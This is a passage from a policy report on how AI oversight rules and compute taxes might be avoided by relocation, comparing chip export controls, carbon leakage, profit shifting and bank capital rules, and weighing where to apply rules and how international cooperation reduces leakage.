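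Under the rule, Chinese companies can still rent compute below the threshold, and Nanos and colleagues point out that they can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Congress is considering further legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's prediction that Chinese developers may train models in China and run them overseas. That would reverse the usual expectation that training moves more easily than inference. The reason is probably that training needs a large block of chips in one place and inference doesn't.

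The rule has also affected companies it wasn't aimed at. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they couldn't deliver existing orders. It requires a licence for these sales and doesn't ban them outright, but sellers may prefer to lose some business while they work out what the rule means.

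### Did the controls slow China down or build up its chip industry?

The main evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers is how little compute those developers have. About 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China, and buyers there offer several times the American price, which they probably would not do if they had good alternatives. A rough calculation suggests that diversion has not replaced most of the compute the controls withheld. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that China had acquired about 1.2 million legally, including its own chips. If we assume, for illustration, that China would have had a quarter of the world total (5.5 million) without the controls, then the controls withheld 4.3 million and diversion replaced 15% of that, or 7–37% across Epoch AI's range. If Chinese companies also rented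 a tenth of the commercial pool, that would replace another 21%.

The assumed quarter matters a lot, and nobody can observe what China would have bought. Having less compute has also not kept Chinese models far behind American ones, as the narrow performance gap mentioned earlier shows.

Others argue that the controls created Nvidia's future competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that they encourage China to develop its own chips. He has an obvious commercial interest in selling there, but demand did not simply return when the United States relaxed its rules. The United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that Beijing has also been reluctant to let companies buy the H200, and that by September 2026 Nvidia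 had managed only tightly controlled shipments. China might have favoured its own chips anyway, but the controls gave it a much stronger reason to do so.

Both accounts can be right over different periods. In the first few years, Chinese buyers had few substitutes, so their demand for Nvidia chips was inelastic and the controls hurt them a lot. As the controls continue, Chinese companies invest more in alternatives and their demand becomes more elastic. How quickly this happens depends partly on other controls, since Huawei's output could shrink relative to Nvidia's if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Chinese manufacturers could therefore take over most of their home market and still fall further behind the rest of the world.

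### What differs for oversight rules

A Chinese company that wants a Blackwell chip can't legally buy one at any price, so it must either avoid the controls or go without. A developer under an oversight rule can report, test and carry on. If complying costs 3%, the developer has no reason to pay several times the normal price for smuggled hardware or spend years developing a new chip. The scale of chip diversion is therefore poor evidence of how many firms would evade a reporting duty, except perhaps for the few whose projects a regulator might stop.

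Renting abroad is more relevant. A restricted company that rented openly in Malaysia probably paid close to the market price, because providers were competing for legal business. An oversight rule that covered only computing within a country's borders would leave that country's developers the same option, and a 3% saving could make it worthwhile. They wouldn't need to smuggle anything, but they would need spare capacity abroad.

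Governments also have more power over the companies an oversight rule would cover than over the foreign buyers that export controls target. The United States can't easily punish a buyer in Shenzhen, whose own government wants it to have more compute, while American authorities can reach the offices, staff and customers of a developer in California. But few other governments could copy the American export controls, which work abroad because the most advanced chips depend on American technology. That dependence could also let the United States offer chips as a reward to countries that adopt oversight.

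A rule that applies to a company's headquarters or ultimate parent is harder to escape by moving the computing, but enforcing it requires finding out who the parent is. That can be difficult even for companies operating in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners.

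## How much activity moved under carbon prices, corporate taxes and bank rules?

Carbon prices, corporate taxes and bank capital requirements resemble an AI oversight rule more closely than chip export controls do, because a firm can bear the cost and keep operating. They also vary by country and apply to things that can move, and researchers have long measured their effects. None of the estimates below is about AI, and they measure different things (emissions, reported profits and loans), so a 30% rate in one field isn't equivalent to a 30% rate in another.

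### Carbon prices

Since 2005, the EU Emissions Trading System has required power stations and industrial plants to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of permits, and firms can trade them. Factories outside the system need no permit, and European industry warned that production would move to them.

Simulations gave that warning some support. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies of schemes like the EU's. The predicted leakage rate averaged 27%, but ranged from −8% to 90%. (A negative rate means that emissions outside the scheme also fall, for instance because cleaner technology spreads.) Predicted leakage was about 5 percentage points lower for every extra 10 percentage points of the world's emissions that a scheme covered.

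Studies of what happened after carbon prices took effect mostly found less leakage than predicted. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence of leakage in trade flows, measured both in money and in the carbon emitted to make the goods. In preliminary work, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, they estimated that carbon costs ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price, and found no link between those costs and imports.

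Wang and Kuusi (2024) disagree. In *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, they used newer trade data and found that the system had raised the carbon content of EU imports and lowered that of exports.

Chen and colleagues also pooled the more reliable studies of each way in which activity could move.

| What could move | Studies pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in goods | 3 | No significant effect |
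| Emissions within one company | 4 | No significant effect overall, but some in China |
| Electricity generation between US states | 4 | Small significant rise in coal generation outside the schemes; overall rise not significant |
| New investment | 4 | Significant leakage |

*Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, by Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, tracked multinationals' emissions by region from 2007 to 2014 and found no significant shift out of the EU.

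Low permit prices explain part of the gap between the simulations and the later studies. Permits cost around €5 in 2012 and 2013, while the European Commission had assumed €30 when it decided which industries were at risk. Firms also received many of their permits free. A factory with free permits still has a reason to pollute less, since it can sell the ones it doesn't use. But it loses the permits if it closes, which gives it a reason to stay. Moving a steelworks or cement plant also means giving up expensive equipment, skilled staff and nearby suppliers.

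Simulations can cover the whole economy, including leakage through cheaper fuel, which studies of trade in goods can't detect. Finding no effect on trade therefore doesn't prove that the 27% estimate was wrong. But many simulations assume that capital can't move between countries, which rules out the investment leakage that later studies found.

Investment can move even when the carbon price is low. China's regional pilot schemes charged only about $5 a tonne on average, yet within four years they had pushed investment towards places outside the schemes, both in China and abroad. In France and Germany, investment leakage was stronger in industries that are easier to move or need less capital. Most of the European studies cover years when firms received many free permits. Permits have since become more expensive and fewer are free, so leakage may have grown.

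### Asking managers whether they would leave

Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013), in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, tried to measure directly how willing firms were to relocate. In 2009, their team telephoned managers at 761 manufacturing firms in Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom. They asked whether carbon pricing without free permits would force the firm to move part of its production elsewhere or close the site.

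Interviewers scored each answer from 1 to 5. A firm that expected no harm scored 1, one that expected to move at least 10% of its production or jobs scored 3, and one that expected to close scored 5. Managers didn't know that anyone was scoring their answers, and interviewers knew nothing about the firm beyond its contact details.

The average score was 1.87, or 2.14 among firms in the trading system. Scores were highest in industries such as glass, fuels, and iron and steel, but the average firm did not expect to close and leave in any industry. The scores are based on stated intentions, and managers who want free permits have a reason to exaggerate. But the scores seem to reflect more than exaggeration, because employment did worse in high-scoring industries than in low-scoring ones when energy became more expensive at home than abroad.

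The interviewers then asked how the answer would change if the firm received free permits for 80% of its emissions. Most firms said it wouldn't change. Some of these firms may have been likely to leave either way, but the low scores suggest that most would have stayed without the free permits.

A payment such as free permits reduces relocation only if it changes a firm's decision. Suppose one firm has a 60% chance of leaving with or without free permits, while permits would cut another firm's chance from 20% to 5%. If both have the same number of jobs and emissions, the government should give the permits to the second firm, even though the first is more likely to leave.

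Martin and colleagues simulated governments following this principle. They found that giving firms free permits for only 14% of emissions would lead to the same expected job losses as giving them free permits for all their emissions. Keeping the expected leakage of emissions the same would take free permits for 25%. Allowing for sampling error, the figures could be as high as 31% and 39%. They also depend on how Martin and colleagues converted scores into probabilities, for example by treating a score of 3 as a 10% chance of leaving.

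The EU's rules for 2013 onwards were poorly targeted too. They protected industries that were very carbon-intensive, very exposed to foreign trade, or moderately both. Carbon intensity predicted the managers' scores well, but trade exposure didn't, and most of the protected industries qualified through trade exposure. Much of the compensation therefore went to firms no more likely to leave than unprotected ones.

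### Corporate taxes

A company can move its taxable profit without moving its staff, machines or customers. For example, a subsidiary in a high-tax country can pay a large licence fee to a sister company in a tax haven, which reduces profit in the first country and increases it in the second.

Economists usually measure the response as a semi-elasticity, the percentage change in reported profit when the tax rate rises by one percentage point. Beer et al., in *International Corporate Tax Avoidance*, combined many firm-level estimates in a meta-analysis. According to World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, that study and an earlier one found that reported profit falls by a little over 1% for each percentage point. If a country raised its rate from 25% to 26%, a subsidiary that had reported $100 million in profit would report about $99 million.

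Other methods give very different answers. *Profit-Shifting Elasticities, Channels, and the Role of Tax Havens* (2024) looks at how companies respond to tax notches, which are thresholds in anti-avoidance laws where the tax they owe changes abruptly. It suggests a semi-elasticity of only about 0.22. Studies using country-level data find responses far larger than 1%. One possible reason is that profit moves mainly to places with almost no tax, so an average across ordinary tax differences misses much of it.

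None of these figures shows how much real business moves. Ferrari, Laffitte and colleagues (2022), in *Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms*, estimate that the profits companies shift on paper to tax havens are about three times as elastic as the profits they earn from real activity.

An AI developer could make a similar move on paper by transferring ownership of a model to a foreign subsidiary while keeping its engineers and chips where they were. The transfer might let it escape a rule based on the owner's location without changing how it built the model, but it would not help the developer escape a rule based on where the computing took place.

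### Bank capital requirements

Banks fund their loans with deposits, other borrowing and capital, which comes mainly from shareholders. Regulators require a minimum share of this funding to be capital so that a bank can absorb losses. Capital tends to be the most expensive source of funding, so a higher requirement makes lending less profitable.

Between 1998 and 2007, the British regulator set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank, from 8% to 23% of its assets, weighted for risk. It applied these requirements to British banks and to foreign banks' British subsidiaries, which are separate companies. Foreign banks could also lend through branches, which were legally part of the parent. Branches followed the parent's home country's rules, typically a minimum of 8%, so they could face different requirements from other lenders in the same city.

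*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used this difference to measure leakage, with data on 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches. When the regulator raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, the bank's growth in lending to businesses outside finance fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points. The higher requirement probably caused the fall, because the regulator mostly based its decisions on a bank's organisation and systems, not on how fast it was lending.

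For each 1% that regulated banks cut their lending, foreign branches serving the same industries increased theirs by about 3% in response. But the average branch lent only £630 million, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. After allowing for the number and size of each, Aiyar and colleagues calculated that branches replaced about a third of the lost lending.

That is a lot, because the averages imply that the branches did only about 10% of the lending in the study. In the leakage formula from earlier, lenders with a 10% share would replace a third of the loss only if their supply were about five times as elastic as demand. The branches could respond quickly because they were already in the country and knew the local borrowers.

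Total leakage was probably higher than a third, because businesses could also borrow directly from abroad or issue bonds. Aiyar and colleagues expected these sources to matter less, since lenders need local knowledge to judge most borrowers other than very large international firms. Preliminary work also suggested that banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain shifted loans from the subsidiary to the branch, and that this shift was larger than the one between unrelated lenders.

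### How AI compares

The table compares the three fields with AI on features that affect how easily activity moves. The AI cost figures are The Future Society's estimates for complying with a draft of the EU's AI Act.

| Feature | Carbon-intensive industry | Profits shifted on paper | UK bank lending | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule | 0.1–50% of product price | Often a fifth or more of profit | Extra capital for each loan | 0.07–1.3% of investment in a model |
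| Fixed assets | Large plants | Almost none | Offices and lending staff | Data centres, though many developers rent |
| Dependence on local customers | Varies by product | None | High | Low for training, higher for some services |
| Remote delivery | Needs shipping, except electricity | Immediate | Limited by local knowledge | Easy over the internet |
| Number of firms | Thousands | Thousands | 277 in the study | A handful of leading developers |

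AI can be delivered remotely, so it can move more easily than most heavy industry. Electricity is a closer comparison than steel because it also reaches buyers over a wire. When north-eastern American states put a price on power stations' emissions, they generated less of their own power and imported more, mainly from nearby gas plants outside the scheme. Some of this gas power replaced coal power, so total emissions could fall even though generation moved.

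The carbon studies found clearer evidence of leakage in new investment than in trade. That matters more for AI than for an established industry like cement, because computing capacity is growing quickly.

Cloud providers with data centres in several countries can already move work between them, much as a banking group with both a subsidiary and a branch can move lending from one to the other. A developer that rents its compute can probably relocate more easily than a cement works, but less easily than a company can shift profits through a licence fee, because the developer still needs chips, electricity and engineers.

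The low cost of oversight should make firms less likely to leave. A developer facing a rule that costs 1% of its investment has much less to gain from moving than a company that could avoid a 25% tax on its profits. China's pilot schemes are a reason for caution because they shifted investment even at a low carbon price, though some of it only had to move to another part of China.

Scarce computing capacity abroad also limits how much AI activity can move at first, whereas foreign banks' branches in Britain could lend more without building anything. But AI training is less tied to local customers than lending is.

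The small number of leading AI developers makes them easier for a regulator to watch but makes averages from other industries less useful. One unusual branch among Britain's 173 foreign bank branches would hardly have changed the leakage estimate, but if one of five leading AI developers moved its training abroad, it could take much more than a fifth of the computing that the rule was meant to cover.

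## What should a rule apply to if it is to be hard to avoid?

A government can apply an AI rule to data centres, to the companies that rent out compute, to chips, to developers or to sales. Some of these are much easier to move than others, so a 3% cost could cause a lot of avoidance if it fell on one of them and hardly any if it fell on another.

Tax theory has a principle for making this choice. In the 1920s, the economist Frank Ramsey worked out how a government can raise a given sum while changing people's behaviour as little as possible. *In Praise of Frank Ramsey* (2015) gives his result for small taxes and straight-line supply and demand curves. If e is the elasticity of demand for a good (as a positive number) and v is the elasticity of supply, the best tax, as a share of the price, is proportional to:

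1/e + 1/v

Suppose that a country can tax computing in its data centres or AI services sold to its residents. The elasticity of supply is 4 for both. The elasticity of demand is 2 for computing, because customers can buy it abroad, but only 0.5 for the services. The formula gives 0.75 for computing and 2.25 for services, so the tax rate on services should be three times as high.

An oversight rule, unlike a tax, is meant to change behaviour. The regulator wants developers to test their models much more and wants few of them to leave. The principle helps only with limiting how many leave.

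Elasticity also depends partly on how the government designs the rule. *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income* (Slemrod and Kopczuk, 2000) shows that a government can influence how strongly taxpayers respond to a tax, for example by choosing which income to tax. Taxpayers have fewer ways to escape a tax that has few exemptions and is well enforced. *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income* (Kopczuk, 2003) estimates that a 1986 American tax reform cut the cost of collecting an extra dollar by 2 cents, about half of it because of a broader tax base. The effect is modest, and personal income is very different from compute.

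Coverage could matter more for AI. In the earlier leakage example with elastic supply abroad, a rule that covered 75% of the world's compute had a leakage rate of 50%. Extending coverage to 85% would cut the rate to 38%, even if customers and data centres remained just as sensitive to price.

### Five places to apply a rule

The table gives rough answers for each point of application, based on the evidence in earlier sections.

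| The rule applies to | Lawful way out | Cost of escaping | Time needed | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in the country | Compute abroad | Low for tenants, high for owners | Days if there is spare capacity, about two years to build | Where the large sites are and what they run |
| Compute providers, including their foreign sites | Switch to a provider based elsewhere | Moving data and adapting software | Weeks to months | Who the customers are and how much they use in total |
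| Chips | Use older or different chips | Slower or more expensive computing | Months to years | Who holds the chips, including after resale |
| Developers based in the country | Move the parent company | Legal work, taxes and perhaps staff | Months | Who owns and controls the developer |
| Sales to customers in the country | Give up those customers | The profit from that market | Immediate | Where the customers are and which models serve them |

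Few governments could achieve much with a rule on data centres alone. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted the cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres) of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. They found regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with AI chips. But only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, offered the H100, the leading chip at the time. The count is now three years old, and it leaves out private data centres and the number of chips in each region. Still, it suggests that most countries have little advanced compute within their borders to regulate.

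Electricity contracts can make it more expensive for the owner of a data centre to leave. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a tariff in Ohio under which large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The tariff is meant to protect other customers from the cost of speculative projects, but it also means that an owner that moved its work abroad would save little on electricity. Companies can take this into account when choosing a new site, so such a tariff might keep existing data centres where they are while encouraging companies to build new ones elsewhere.

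A rule on compute providers can still apply when their customers move work abroad. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. If an American rule covered all of their sites, a developer that moved its work from Microsoft's data centres in Virginia to Microsoft's in Europe would still be subject to it. To avoid the rule, the developer would have to find a provider outside American jurisdiction with enough chips. However, other governments may object to such a rule. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that it can be hard to enforce a law on computers in another country, and Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments.

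A regulator that sets rules for chip sales has few sellers to watch, and its rules would soon cover most compute. If the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, chips sold before the rule make up only 40% of the total by the end of it. But the regulator loses much of its control after the sale, as the export controls have shown, and only a few governments have power over the companies that design or make advanced chips.

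A rule based on a developer's corporate home is easy to apply but may be easy to escape. If the rule depends on where the parent company is registered, the developer can change that without moving its engineers. Escaping is far more expensive when the rule depends on where managers and engineers work, because the company has to persuade them to move too.

A rule on sales is the hardest of the five for a large developer to escape lawfully. But a small foreign seller with a website and no staff or assets in the country can ignore the regulator's fines, and its customers may not know or care that it doesn't comply.

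### What compute providers can tell a regulator

Know-your-customer duties are the best-developed proposal for regulating compute providers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would check their largest customers' identities, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The scheme would cover customers whose total use exceeds a compute threshold.

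Providers can apply such a threshold using their billing records, because they charge by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Suppose an H100 performs 400 trillion operations per second in practice, about 40% of its maximum. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours. A customer would need more than 30,000 chips to finish it in three months, so the provider would almost certainly notice.

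Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably also distinguish training from inference using information they mostly already have. But a provider can't currently verify which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Know-your-customer duties could therefore help a regulator find a developer that hadn't reported a large training run, but would help it much less to check whether a developer that did report had tested its model properly.

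Some of the most important developers, such as Google and Meta, own their data centres. If the duties applied only to rented compute, these developers would avoid them, and other large customers would have a reason to build their own data centres. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that a company shouldn't be able to avoid the duties by classifying its use as internal. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might monitor their own use and keep the same kind of records.

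But such a company would be reporting on itself. A regulator could compare its reports with records of chip purchases and electricity use. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, the training run above would use about 45 megawatts for three months. An electricity supplier would see that on its meters, but it couldn't tell whether the company was using the chips to train one large model or to answer millions of users' questions.

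### Taxing electricity or taxing tokens

Virginia now has an origin-based charge on computing. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centres 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use between July 2026 and June 2028. The tax also covers electricity that data centres generate themselves, so an owner can't avoid it by installing gas turbines. If several companies share a site, whoever is responsible for the electricity account owes the tax.

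A site with a maximum load of 100 megawatts that runs at 90% of that load pays about $8.7 million a year in tax, according to *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs* (Donnellan, 2026). This is a small cost for an AI data centre. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the tax adds 2.2 cents per chip-hour, or about 0.7% of the $3.21 hourly cost of running a B300 chip in the United States in the earlier example.

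Virginia kept its sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which Donnellan reports was worth about $1.94 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. That figure comes from the companies themselves and includes local taxes. For the 100-megawatt site, the exemption would save about $200 million when the owner first bought the chips, or as much as 24 years of the electricity tax. Virginia therefore taxes data centres lightly when companies decide where to build and more heavily once they are operating. This fits the least-response principle, as long as companies don't expect much higher taxes later.

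The tax expires after two years, about as long as a large site takes to build. A company that decided in July 2026 to build elsewhere to escape the tax would therefore avoid little or none of it unless Virginia extended it. Moving also saves less if other places raise their taxes on data centres. Donnellan reports that Sweden and Norway have ended reduced electricity tax rates for data centres, and that Finland planned to do so in July 2026.

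Virginia can keep at most $600 million a year from the tax and has to refund the rest, less administrative costs, in proportion to what each data centre paid. The tax would raise $600 million if data centres used about 54.5 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year. If they used 60 terawatt-hours, the refund would cut the average rate from 1.1 to about 1.0 cents per kilowatt-hour. If some of them then left and total use fell to 55 terawatt-hours, Virginia would still keep $600 million, and the remaining data centres would pay a slightly higher average rate. The state's revenue therefore wouldn't show that companies were leaving unless use fell below about 54.5 terawatt-hours.

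Early collections show little about how firms have responded. The first raised $25 million (Kutner 2026, *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*). October's raised $66.5 million, bringing the total to $91.4 million four months into the fiscal year. Virginia expects the tax to raise $600 million over the full year (Schmidt 2026, *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*). Data centres can't have more than doubled their electricity use in a month, so the difference between the two collections probably reflects the timing of payments.

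Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a destination-based alternative. An AI company would pay a percentage of what it charges for tokens (10% in their example) to the government of the country where customers use them. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a business that bought AI services from another business would not pay it.

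To compare the two taxes, suppose a developer sells $2 billion of AI services a year to consumers, $1.2 billion in country A and $800 million in country B. It serves both countries from the 100-megawatt site above, which is in A and costs $1.3 billion a year to run. That leaves a profit of $700 million, of which $420 million comes from customers in A. Computing in B would cost 1% more. A could raise $8.7 million a year from this developer with either Virginia's electricity tax or a tax of about 0.7% on tokens sold in A.

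| Response | Electricity tax saved | Token tax saved | Yearly cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve B's customers from B | $3.5 million | None | $5.2 million in higher computing costs |
| Serve all customers from B | $8.7 million | None | $13 million in higher computing costs |
| Stop selling in A | $5.2 million | $8.7 million | $420 million in lost profit |

At these rates, the developer doesn't move under either tax. If A triples both rates, moving all the computing to B saves $26 million a year in electricity tax and costs $13 million a year. Even if the move also had a one-time cost of $20 million, the developer would recover it in less than two years. Under the token tax, moving the computing still saves nothing, and the developer would rather pay $26 million than lose $420 million.

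The electricity tax also lets a competitor that computes in B undercut the developer in both countries, because the competitor doesn't pay it. The token tax gives neither company an advantage, since both pay the same rate on what they sell in A and nothing on what they sell in B.

The token tax is harder to administer. An electricity supplier already meters a data centre's use, but a token tax requires the government to know where customers are and whether they are consumers or businesses. Irwin and colleagues also note that only the company running a model can see everything the model generates, so the company can misreport the number of tokens. They propose that compute providers check the count from outside, apply a standard rate for that type of model if the check fails, and inspect the model's internal workings as a last resort.

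This proposal weakens one of the main advantages of a destination-based tax. If the computing happens abroad, the customers' country needs a foreign compute provider to do the checking. It may be easier to tax the amount on the customer's bill, especially for a monthly subscription, where the number of tokens doesn't affect the price. Customers can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, which leaves no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models as a problem for further research.

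Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also prefer taxing AI services to taxing compute, but their reason doesn't depend on firms moving abroad. They treat compute as capital, so a tax on it discourages investment. A tax on services sold to consumers raises money without distorting how businesses produce things, so they would exempt business use. They think a compute tax would become more important if AI systems dominated production and used much of the output for their own purposes, because a tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy.

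That argument is about raising revenue. Its exemption for business use would be a mistake in a safety rule, because a model that helps someone attack a computer network is equally dangerous whether a consumer or a company pays for it.

Korinek and Lockwood also recommend taxing rents, which are profits beyond what a company needs to make an activity worthwhile. A chip maker with little competition may earn large rents, and in principle a government could tax those rents without reducing the supply of chips. But Korinek and Lockwood warn against treating capital as truly fixed when it only looks fixed in the short run. For example, a heavy tax on data centres could leave existing ones in place but still lead companies to build new ones elsewhere.

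### Staying just below a compute threshold

A developer can sometimes escape a rule without moving anything, by keeping its model just below a threshold. The EU's threshold for extra duties is 10^25 training operations. A US executive order that is no longer in force used 10^26, as did California's vetoed SB 1047. Exceeding such a threshold even slightly brings the full cost of the extra duties.

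Complying with those duties probably costs more, relative to training, at the lower line. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that training a model costs $7–10 million at 10^25 operations and $70–100 million at 10^26. The Future Society's estimates of compliance costs, described earlier, are about €1 million at 10^25 and €1.4 million at 10^26. Compliance would therefore add more than a tenth to the cost of training at 10^25, but only about 2% at 10^26. These percentages are higher than The Future Society's own because it compared compliance costs with the full price of the chips. They also overstate how much compliance costs rise at the EU's line, since some duties apply to smaller general-purpose models too.

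A developer gains by staying below the line if:

compliance cost avoided > profit lost by training a smaller model

To stay below a threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 could cut it by 5% and probably lose little quality, but one planning 5 × 10^25 would have to give up 80% of its compute. We should therefore expect avoidance mainly among developers already close to the threshold, and hardly any among the leading ones, whose profits depend on having the best model.

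If developers respond this way, models should cluster just below the threshold, with a gap just above it. Finding few models above the threshold would not be enough evidence, because few developers can afford very large training runs anyway. Harned describes the incentive but doesn't measure how developers have responded. Nvidia's H20 chip, which fell just below the export-control limits, is a clearer example.

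A developer might also divide a training run among several compute providers so that none of them sees the total. Egan and Heim say that providers would need to cooperate with one another and with the government to limit this. The incentive to divide a run is strongest when it is slightly above the threshold. A run 50 times the threshold would need more than 50 providers, and large runs depend on fast connections between chips. If dividing a $100 million run made it 10% more expensive, the developer would spend $10 million to avoid the $3 million compliance cost in the report's first example. These obstacles may weaken over time, since researchers are getting better at training models across separate sites, as Harned notes.

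More efficient training is a bigger problem for thresholds, because it lets developers fall below them without trying. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today, and the compute needed halves every year. After two years, a developer could reach the same capability with 10^25 operations and no longer exceed the EU's line. Meanwhile, cheaper chips allow more companies to train above the line, so a fixed threshold can also cover more models that are harmless by then.

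Regulators can respond by changing the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as technology improves, and it can also classify a model by its capabilities. But lowering the threshold to catch efficient models would bring in more small developers, and regulators can test a model's capabilities only after the developer has built it.

Companies would have less incentive to stay below a threshold if crossing it added less to their costs. For example, a regulator could require a short notification at 10^25 operations and reserve outside testing for 10^26. It could also base the threshold on something expensive to reduce, such as annual revenue. California and New York use a threshold of $500 million, so a company with $510 million in revenue would have to turn away $10 million of business to escape duties that might cost it $1 million. However, a revenue threshold would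 exempt a well-funded laboratory with no customers, even if its models were very dangerous.

### When the easiest target is the wrong one

The activity that is hardest to move isn't always the one that causes harm. Data centres are easy to find and their electricity is easy to measure, but Virginia's tax applies the same rate to a bank's payment system as to a risky training run. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI is difficult to separate from other computing, since the same electricity may produce both search results and data for training a model. A tax that covers both AI and other computing is harder to avoid, but it gives developers no reason to test their models.

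Rules on sales have a more serious gap. They can require a developer to test a model before customers use it, but thieves might steal the model during development, or the developer might use it only within the company and never trigger the rule. To cover these risks, a government needs duties that apply during training, even though developers can move training more easily than they can replace their customers.

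The least-response principle can also be unfair. It puts the heaviest burden on whoever has the fewest alternatives, such as a hospital that depends on one supplier, and the lightest on companies that can easily leave. For a tax, a government might accept a little more avoidance to spread the cost more fairly.

Rules designed around large companies can also protect them from competition. A provider with thousands of customers can spread the cost of identity checks and record-keeping more easily than a new one can. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because their proposal covers only workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That limit also leaves small workloads outside the rule. If a regulator lowers the threshold to cover them, more small firms have to pay compliance costs that would be minor for large ones.

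## What can governments do together or at the border to limit avoidance?

Leakage under an origin-based rule depends partly on how much of the world's compute the rule covers. One government can change that share only slowly, but it jumps when another country adopts the same rule, because the rule then covers all of that country's data centres too. Governments that can't persuade others to join can still act alone by setting conditions on imported AI services, penalising companies that build abroad or rewarding those that stay.

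### How cooperation changes the arithmetic

In the earlier example with elastic supply abroad (u = 4 and e = 1), a rule that covered 75% of the world's compute had a leakage rate of 50%. Raising coverage to 90% leaves only 10% of supply outside, so the rate becomes:

0.10 × 4 / (1 + 0.10 × 4) = 29%

The table continues the example, again assuming that the rule costs 5% of the price and that r = 1.

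| Share of compute covered | Leakage rate | World price | Output outside | Data-centre revenue outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | +1.4% | +5.5% | +6.9% |
| 90% | 29% | +2.0% | +7.8% | +9.9% |
| 95% | 17% | +2.2% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 99% | 4% | +2.4% | +9.8% | +12.4% |

As more countries join, leakage falls but staying out becomes more profitable. Every holdout has the same 5% cost advantage over regulated competitors, but a late holdout benefits from it on more hours of computing because the higher world price has led its data centres to expand. It also competes with fewer other holdouts for developers that want to leave. So the last few countries may be the hardest to recruit, even if they don't object to the rule.

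Which countries join an agreement matters as much as how many join. The older estimate of national shares is 75% for the United States, 15% for China, just under 5% for the EU and about 5% for everyone else. On those figures, an agreement between the United States and the EU would cover almost 80% of the total and have a leakage rate of about 44%. If every country except China joined, the leakage rate would be 38%. The United States could reach 90% coverage only if China joined.

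Even an agreement with very high coverage leaves room for a dangerous project. At 99% coverage, the extra computing outside the agreement is only about 0.1% of the world total. But the world had around 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 0.1% would be roughly 22,000, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in four or five months if they were all in one place. Cooperation reduces the total amount of leakage much more reliably than it prevents one determined developer from training elsewhere.

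### Common standards

Countries don't need identical rules to discourage relocation, because a firm that moves saves only the difference in compliance costs. The developer in the earlier example would pay $3 million a year to comply at home, while moving would cost it $8 million once and $1 million a year in lost profit. If its destination adopted a rule that cost $2 million a year, moving would save only $1 million a year. That saving would cancel the lost profit, so the developer would never recover the $8 million.

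Bank regulators have used common standards to deal with the kind of leakage that Aiyar and colleagues measured in Britain, from regulated banks to foreign branches. Under the Basel III agreement of 2010, when a country raises its "countercyclical buffer" (extra capital that banks build up during a lending boom), regulators in other member countries apply the same buffer to their own banks' loans there, up to a limit. AI regulators could do something similar. If Britain required a test, the United States could require it of American developers that serve British customers, and Britain could accept the American results.

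The 15% global minimum tax on company profits, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, addresses the holdout problem. If a tax haven charges a multinational 5%, other countries can collect the remaining 10%, so the haven's low rate no longer attracts much profit. But in January 2026, after American pressure, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with US parent companies from the main top-up taxes, an exception that a small country couldn't have won.

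The main objection to common standards is that governments tend to agree on whatever the least willing important member will accept. They can also adopt a standard and then not enforce it. And if every country uses the same bad test, none can learn from a country that tried a better one.

### A club with access to chips

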